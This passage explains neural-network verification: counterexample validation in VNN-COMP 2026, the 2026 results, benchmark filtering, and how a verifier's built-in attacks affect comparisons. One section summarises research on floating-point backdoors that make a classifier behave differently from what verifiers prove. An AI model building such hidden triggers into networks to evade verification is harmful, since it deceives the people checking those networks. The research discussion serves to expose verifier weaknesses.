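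A tool can find a real violation and then report it incorrectly. David Shriver, one of DNNF's developers, entered a new tool called Agate in the 2026 competition. A last-minute bug in the step that prepares counterexamples made them invalid. Agate got no credit for any violation, and the organisers recorded 955 wrong answers. On a benchmark of 1,080 text-classification problems, the best tools found violations on 662 and Agate gave a wrong answer on 661, so its search was probably working well. Without validation, Agate would have looked like one of the best tools for finding violations on that benchmark.

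### How VNN-COMP 2026 checks a violation

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that met the constraints within a fixed tolerance, which changes the problem. For example, the property "f(x) is above −0.10005" is true because f never falls below −0.1 in the region. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 1.00005 would still pass as a counterexample, because it is only just outside the region and f is −0.10005 there. The input x = 1 would pass too, because its output of −0.1 is within 0.0001 of a violation. The organisers could therefore have marked both a proof of this property and a "counterexample" to it as correct.

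Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule, which works as follows:

1. The organisers take the input from the tool's file and ignore any output values written there.
2. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, with no tolerance.
3. They run the network on this input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0), on the CPU of the machine type that the tool's team chose.
4. If the recomputed output also satisfies the specification exactly, the sat result is correct, and any tool that returned unsat on the same instance gets a penalty.
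5. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool's unsat.
6. Any other sat result is incorrect.

The input x = 1.00005 now fails at step 2. The input x = 1 reaches step 5, so a tool that submits it still earns points even though the property is true. The rule protects the correct proof from a penalty, but two contradictory answers can still both earn points.

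The rule also can't settle which arithmetic is correct, because ONNX Runtime rounds too. If it adds the four terms from the table in the first order, it confirms a violation that doesn't exist in real arithmetic, and a verifier with a correct proof gets a penalty. If it uses the second order, the same input passes only within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the software and hardware the same makes the outcome repeatable but still dependent on the implementation.

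In one of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, every violation is a borderline case. Like the NP-hardness proof, the benchmark encodes logic puzzles as networks, so a violation needs every input to be exactly 0 or 1. To enforce this, the network adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs x, and the total must be at most 0. The expression is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the total for any violation is exactly 0. If a tool returns 0.99999 for one input instead of 1, the total is 0.00001 and the answer is accepted only because of the tolerance. If it returns 0.999, the total is 0.001 and the answer is wrong, even though the tool has in effect solved the puzzle.

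### Networks designed to exploit rounding

The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic can be large enough to hide a completely different network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed this in *No Soundness in the Real World* by adding backdoors to a handwritten-digit classifier. A backdoor is a hidden component that changes the network's behaviour when something triggers it. Here the trigger was how the computer adds numbers, so it didn't depend on the image.

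One trigger computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Three other triggers depend on the order of addition. The hardest for verifiers adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a huge number, which gives 512. If the huge number is added before the ones, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, so the result is 0 and the backdoor activates.

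The networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor was off and 0.11% when it was on. Even the number of images processed at once could activate it. One network, running in PyTorch on a GPU, had an accuracy of 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A configuration passed if it verified none of the images as robust, since the backdoor could change the prediction for every one of them.

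| Trigger | Did it activate in the environments tested? | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest | Yes, in 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | Yes, in 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | No | 0 of 10 |

The tools included MIPVerify and β-CROWN (which α,β-CROWN builds on), but not Neurify, nnenum or VeriNet. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the third trigger to luck, for instance because those tools compute wider bounds.

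The failures show that the proofs don't carry over to the program that runs. The proofs may still be valid for real arithmetic, which is all that most of these verifiers guarantee. Somebody has to design a network to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary networks have the same problem. The problem matters most when the person who supplies the network has a reason to deceive whoever verifies it.

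More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round. Bounds from interval arithmetic are safe if the deployed network always uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the verifier. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. An attack that runs on the deployed program has an advantage here, because any violation it finds really occurs in that program.

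### Checking the program instead of the model

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, general tools for checking C programs that do account for rounding, on 912 problems with known answers. The problems ranged from single functions to whole networks, and the time limit was 900 seconds. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly.

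Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were reports of violations that don't exist and 10 were false proofs. CBMC, the tool with the most correct answers, was right 371 times and wrong 121 times. Many of these errors involved functions from C's math library, such as the exponential. When the researchers gave the tools code for these functions, CBMC gave almost no wrong answers on the problems that use them.

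ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but older versions gave up to 295 wrong answers on the same problems. The cause was an error in one of ESBMC's proof algorithms, which nobody had noticed until the researchers released an earlier version of their benchmark. Other verifiers may contain similar errors that no benchmark has exposed.

### Bugs in Neurify, Marabou and ERAN

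Developers can still look for bugs without known answers by comparing tools. In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) did this with Marabou, ERAN and Neurify. They started from a small digit classifier and a robustness property, then repeatedly altered one or the other, for example by shuffling a neuron's weights or raising ε from 0.1 to 0.15. They gave each new problem to all three tools, treated an answer that differed from the others as a bug, and also counted crashes.

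Xie and Zhang found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both ERAN bugs and fixed one, while the other three remained unconfirmed. Xie and Zhang don't say how many of the five were crashes, so this isn't evidence that Neurify has ever returned a false unsat. Comparing tools also misses mistakes that all of them share, because their results will agree.

### Violations planted to catch false proofs

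Troxell and colleagues built instances whose properties all hold by design, so these instances can expose a false sat but not a false unsat. SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, can expose both. The team designed some of its 60 problems to contain violations that standard attacks such as PGD rarely find.

A small function shows how to hide a violation from gradients. Take

g(x) = 0.1 − 400 ReLU(x − 0.7) + 800 ReLU(x − 0.7005) − 400 ReLU(x − 0.701), for x in [0, 1],

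and the property "g(x) is above 0". The value of g is 0.1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.701, where it dips to −0.1. Outside the dip the gradient is zero, so PGD doesn't move. It succeeds only if it starts inside the dip, which happens once in a thousand random starts. A verifier that splits on the three ReLUs gets four linear pieces and finds the violation immediately. SoundnessBench's networks are much larger, with about 12,000 inputs, but they test the same weakness.

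These are the results from the 2026 competition, as reported by Ladner and colleagues:

| Tool | Accepted unsat | Accepted sat | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

SuperSimple, which relies on an ordinary PGD attack to find violations, found none of the planted ones, while α,β-CROWN found 45. n2v also uses PGD and found 14, so the attack settings or n2v's other methods probably matter. α,β-CROWN's top result calls for some caution because its own team designed the benchmark, although the tool also gave a wrong answer on it.

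The competition's count of wrong answers includes both false proofs and sat results with an invalid or missing counterexample. If α,β-CROWN's 45 violations are all exact, at least seven of NeuralSAT's eight wrong answers were on problems that do have a violation. The totals don't show whether NeuralSAT returned unsat on these, which would make it unsound, or returned sat without a valid counterexample, which would not.

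Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the competition, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. This is encouraging, but a false unsat counts as wrong only if some tool submits a valid violation. Ladner and colleagues mention judging results against known answers as an idea for later editions.

Some benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a wrong unsat. For the vision-transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which PGD found a violation in 1,000 restarts, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat on all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a violation, so all 200 counted as correct, and a program that always printed "unsat" would have got the same score. ACT's proofs may well be valid, but on a benchmark of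 digit images with realistic distortions, it gave wrong answers on seven of the eight problems with violations.

### SobolBox: unsat without a proof

The falsifier SobolBox returns unsat when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. If none of the inputs it tried on the function g fell in the dip, it would find an output of 0.1 everywhere and wrongly return unsat.

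The competition accepted 204 of SobolBox's unsat results. All but one were on benchmarks with at most five inputs, where sampling covers the region well. SobolBox returned unsat 115 times on ACAS Xu, and all of these results were correct, judging by the verifiers that solved every instance.

SobolBox's two wrong answers were on a benchmark of 21 image-generation problems. It answered all of them, and the best verifiers found two more violations than it did, so the wrong answers were probably false unsats. The competition accepted nine of its unsats there, although no verifier proved more than eight. SobolBox therefore got credit for at least one unsat that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had not proved.

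These results are useful as predictions, but counting them as proofs would make SobolBox look like a verifier. The same applies to any other method with only a statistical guarantee. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes such a method for large networks.

### When an attack can refute a proof

Every sat result counted in a comparison needs a validated counterexample, including results from attacks. The check should use the original network and property, because the layers that DNNF adds can introduce rounding errors of their own. For instance, the prefix that converts a point in the unit cube into an input could place it just outside the permitted region. Counterexamples that pass the check only within a tolerance should be counted separately.

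Validation can't confirm an unsat count, but a single violation can refute an unsat result. The violation must be for the same network, region and property, and large enough to still appear in a different runtime. If it is smaller than the rounding error, the verifier and the attack may both be correct, because a property can hold in exact arithmetic and still fail when the program rounds its calculations.

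This is a way to test nnenum's 25 disputed proofs from the study by Toledo and colleagues. If PGD or another tool found a violation of one of these properties with the same small decoder, nnenum's proof of that property would be wrong. Anyone can look for such a violation in the published logs and rerun the network on the input.

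## What is left to compare now that verifiers contain attacks?

Many current verifiers first attack the network and only try to prove the property if the attack fails. A sat verdict alone therefore doesn't show which part of the tool found the violation, as with nnenum's built-in search.

Verifiers usually search for a violation before starting branch and bound, often with PGD or random samples. If the search finds none, the verifier computes bounds for the whole region and splits the problem only if those bounds are too loose.

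Verifiers run the stages that need little compute first because these settle many instances by themselves. On the example function f, an attack from a good starting point disproves "f(x) is above 0" in a step or two. Only "f(x) is above −0.2" needs splitting, because the triangle bound of −0.22 is slightly too low to prove it.

The tools in VNN-COMP 2026 vary this procedure, according to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. SuperSimple never splits. NNV tests a fixed number of samples and then tries increasingly exact proof methods. Agate runs its attack and splitting in parallel.

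### Eager falsification: trying the likeliest wrong class first

A verifier can also look for violations early without running an attack. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) divides each robustness problem into one subproblem per wrong class. The verifier starts with the class most likely to have a violation and stops once it finds a violation.

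The method first computes rough bounds on every score. Let l be the lowest possible score of the right class and u the highest possible score of a wrong class. The method ranks the wrong classes by u − l, which Guo and colleagues call affinity. If u is below l, the wrong class cannot outscore the right one, so the method skips it. In their example, l is 1 and the three wrong classes have upper bounds of 24, 8 and 0. The verifier starts with the first class (affinity 23), continues with the second (7) and skips the third.

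Guo and colleagues added this step to four verifiers and tested them on 100 MNIST images. They measured the time saved as a multiple of the new running time, so 0 means no change and 1 means twice as fast. The highest values were 4.55 for Neurify, 36.63 for MIPVerify and 218 for DeepZ, an incomplete verifier.

In that test, DeepZ took 2,362 seconds alone and about 11 seconds with the new step, because the rough bounds had already ruled out every wrong class. This speedup has little to do with falsification, since DeepZ proved all 100 images robust and there were no violations to find. Neurify skips impossible classes anyway, so its smaller gain is better evidence for the ordering itself. The gains also disappeared for larger regions, where the rough bounds can't rule out any class. For DeepZ on the smallest network, they fell from 12.39 at ε = 1 to zero at ε = 9.

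The developers of ACT, which came tenth in the 2026 competition, list eager falsification among the ideas behind their search.

### How often must a guess be right?

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose between a machine with a GPU and one with more processor cores but no GPU. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

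Suppose a tool guesses and is right with probability p. The guess gains points on average if

10p > 150(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 15/16, or 93.75%. In practice a tool can only guess unsat, because a sat result needs a valid counterexample. Since only another tool's violation can expose a false unsat, guessing pays whenever the chance of that is below one in 16.

On SafeNLP, a set of 1,080 text-classification problems, two tools were close to this limit. nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 wrong ones (94.0% correct) and scored 310 points. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones (91.8% correct) and scored −3,270 points. The wrong answers weren't necessarily guesses, since the count includes invalid counterexamples. If NeuralSAT had returned unknown in those 86 cases, it would have come third in the competition instead of fourth.

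The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. The overall score is the sum of these scores over all benchmarks. In the published tables, a negative total on a benchmark becomes zero, so a tool that can't solve anything on a benchmark loses nothing by guessing there. This makes guessing much safer than the 15/16 rule implies.

We can use the published counts to calculate the score of a program that prints "unsat" for every instance. It would get 100 on each of the four benchmarks where no tool found a violation, 73 on one with a single violation in 60 instances, and 4 on another. Its scores on the other 18 would be well below zero but count as zero. Its total of about 477 would put it in 12th place, just behind nnenum and ahead of SobolBox.

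### The 2026 results

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. These are the results:

| Place | Tool | Score | sat | unsat | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
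| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The top nine tools each found between 898 and 1,182 violations and proved between 544 and 1,982 properties, so they differ much more in proofs than in violations. n2v found the fourth-most violations but ranked eighth because it proved relatively few properties.

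The rankings are hard to compare with those of the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first in both years. nnenum fell from sixth to 11th because five tools that were not in the 2025 ranking placed ahead of it. Among the seven tools that competed in both years, it was sixth both times.

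NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. Vibecheck, a new entrant, placed above it, and PyRAT overtook it. PyRAT had moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, so its improvement may come partly from the hardware.

### SuperSimple, nnenum and α,β-CROWN

The next table gives the results of three entrants on each benchmark, with sat first and unsat second. A dash means the tool has no published result for that benchmark. SuperSimple and nnenum ran without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN used one.

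| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 186 | 47 / 139 | 38 / 54 | 44 / 139 |
| Cersyve, safety of controllers | 12 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| cGAN, image generation | 21 | 12 / 8 | – | 1 / 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training, photographs | 60 | 11 / 27 | 11 / 0 | – |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 200 | 33 / 127 | 33 / 0 | – |
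| Collins, lifetime of aircraft parts | 62 | 17 / 45 | – | 17 / 45 |
| CORA, digits and photographs | 180 | 127 / 25 | 126 / 21 | 1 / 21 |
| Dist Shift, distorted digits | 72 | 8 / 64 | 8 / 53 | – |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 60 | 1 / 59 | 1 / 14 | 1 / 59 |
| LSNC, stability of a drone controller | 80 | 12 / 68 | – | – |
| MalBeWare, malware | 150 | 29 / 121 | 29 / 120 | 8 / 79 |
| MetaRoom, camera movement | 100 | 6 / 93 | – | 2 / 50 |
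| ML4ACOPF, power flow | 69 | 6 / 62 | 0 / 17 | – |
| NN4Sys, computer systems | 194 | 0 / 194 | 0 / 26 | 0 / 22 |
| ReLUSplitter, altered older problems | 120 | 24 / 96 | 24 / 28 | – |
| SafeNLP, text | 1,080 | 662 / 418 | 662 / 161 | 579 / 262 |
| SAT ReLU, logic puzzles | 100 | 50 / 50 | 34 / 31 | 28 / 3 |
| SoundnessBench, planted violations | 60 | 45 / 14 | 0 / 11 | – |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | 200 | 38 / 139 | 35 / 0 | – |
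| TLLVerifyBench, lattice networks | 32 | 12 / 20 | – | 11 / 3 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 / 0 | – | – |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 18 | 0 / 18 | – | – |
| ViT, vision transformers | 200 | 0 / 123 | – | – |
| YOLO, object detection | 72 | 0 / 66 | 0 / 8 | – |

SuperSimple has results on 16 benchmarks, two of which, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, are artificial tests of verifiers. On the other 14, SuperSimple found 973 violations and α,β-CROWN, the winner, found 992. Without SafeNLP, which supplies most of these violations, the counts are 311 and 330, so SuperSimple's plain PGD attack found 94% as many as α,β-CROWN on a machine without a GPU. On the same 14 benchmarks, SuperSimple completed 502 proofs and α,β-CROWN completed 1,543, so α,β-CROWN's advantage there is almost entirely in proofs.

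α,β-CROWN may have found the 19 additional violations with a stronger attack, with more computing power or by splitting. The counts would be the same in each case, so they don't measure what splitting adds.

SuperSimple's developer also wanted to identify benchmarks that are too easy to tell modern verifiers apart. MalBeWare can barely do so now, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances. The CORA benchmark also hardly separates a simple tool from a sophisticated one, because SuperSimple solved 147 of its 180 instances and the best tools solved 152. No tool solved the remaining 28.

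nnenum has results on only 12 of the 24 benchmarks, which limits its score. On ACAS Xu it gave as many proofs as the leaders. Its weakest result is on the CORA benchmark, where it found one violation while SuperSimple found 126. nnenum has an attack of its own, but the published counts don't show whether it was on, how strong it was, or whether the time limit of about 30 seconds was too short for it.

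α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 38.9 of these come from the traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 14 more violations. On SafeNLP, 14 more violations would have been worth 1.3 points.

### A perfect attack would come ninth

Each benchmark counts equally, whatever its size, so one violation adds more to the score on a small benchmark than on a large one. It adds 8.3 points on Cersyve, which has 12 instances, and 0.09 points on SafeNLP.

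The overall score also includes points for proofs, which attacks can't provide. An attack that matched the best tool's violation count on each benchmark but never returned unsat would find 1,183 violations, more than any entrant did. It would score about 733 points and place ninth, between n2v and SuperSimple.

This is reasonable for a verification competition, where a tool that never proves anything shouldn't win. But it means a low ranking isn't evidence of a weak attack. Someone who wants to know which tool finds the most violations should compare the sat counts for each benchmark, using only benchmarks that the tools support.

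An attack's results also depend on the share of false properties. In the 2026 regular track, the tools found violations on about 35% of the instances, or 23% without SafeNLP, while nearly all the properties in the study by Toledo and colleagues are false. The same attack could therefore look excellent in that study and poor in the competition.

### How the choice of problems limits what an attack can score

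Benchmark designers often remove easy instances, which they identify with simple tools. For the vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which PGD found a violation in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, as well as images that a basic bounding method could easily verify. SuperSimple uses the same two kinds of method, so the filter removed most of what it could have solved. An attack can score on ViT only by finding a violation that all those restarts missed, and no tool found one.

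For CIFAR-100, the same team removed images that basic bounds could verify but kept some with violations, about 18%, to help expose unsound verifiers. SuperSimple found 33 violations, as many as any other tool, but proved no instances safe. It scored 20.6, the same as a perfect attack would have, because the best tool solved 160 instances and only 33 of those have violations.

The designers of the power-flow benchmark adjusted the size of the input region and the permitted error until a simple PGD attack no longer found violations easily. SuperSimple found none, while PyRAT, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each found six. SobolBox found three by sampling the network and optimising from the best samples, so another kind of search could find some of these violations without splitting. The gap between SuperSimple and the verifiers therefore doesn't show that attacks can't find them.

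Filtering with PGD therefore biases a comparison against PGD in particular, and filtering with any other tool would do the same to that tool. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, for example, was selected using the running times of α,β-CROWN. Its designer ran that verifier on 60,000 robustness problems for six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and about 5% timed out. He then chose ten problems per network, including three timeouts, so timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark. The share that α,β-CROWN solves there is a poor guide to how it does on typical images.

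SafeNLP has no such filter. Its designers chose the 1,080 problems at random from a larger collection, and 662 of them have violations. SuperSimple found a violation in each of the 662, so the benchmark can't show whether splitting finds violations that PGD misses.

### The same verifier with its attack on and off

We can still compare a verifier's results with its attack on and off. We would run it twice on each instance, with the same time limit, and log which stage found each violation.

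Suppose that 100 instances have violations. With the attack on, the verifier finds 90 of them, 84 through the attack and six through later stages. With the attack off, it finds 60. Someone deciding whether to leave the attack on would care that the verifier finds 30 more violations with it. For someone who already runs PGD and is wondering whether to install a verifier, the relevant number is the six violations that the attack missed and the later stages found.

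The log is necessary because the totals can be the same with and without the attack. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns sat on the false property of f either way, and the attack only makes it do so sooner.

Two further controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is a separate switch for any gradient search inside the splitting loop, like VeriNet's. The other is a run in which the attack can restart for the whole time limit. If it then finds the six remaining violations, more restarts were enough to find them without splitting.

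The competition results for 2025 and 2026 contain no such test, since the teams chose their tools' settings and the rankings show one result per tool. However, Ladner and colleagues publish the time for each instance, which gives some indirect evidence. On ACAS Xu, three tools found most or all of their violations well before their fastest proofs:

| Tool | Violations found | Time for all or nearly all of them | Exceptions | Fastest proofs |
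|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 47 | 7 to 8 s | None | About 18 s |
| Bright | 46 | Under 0.4 s | At least two took over 35 s | About 1.9 s |
| NeuralSAT | 44 | Under 0.6 s | Two took about 17 s | About 11 s |

NNV's times fit its description as a tool that tests samples first. Those samples apparently produced every violation it reported, so its exact analysis added none. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, and NeuralSAT each seem to have found a few violations at a later stage. Finding these probably didn't require splitting, because NNV found the same ones within about eight seconds.

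SuperSimple's PGD attack missed nine of the 47 violations. In a comparison between only SuperSimple and a complete verifier, those nine would have looked like violations that only splitting can find. But NNV apparently also found them by sampling, which is plausible for networks with five inputs.

Sampling is much less likely to work on images, so the on-off test would be most useful for them. On SoundnessBench, the test would show whether α,β-CROWN found its 45 violations by splitting or with a better attack. But SoundnessBench was designed to defeat PGD, so the result would overstate how useful splitting is on ordinary networks.
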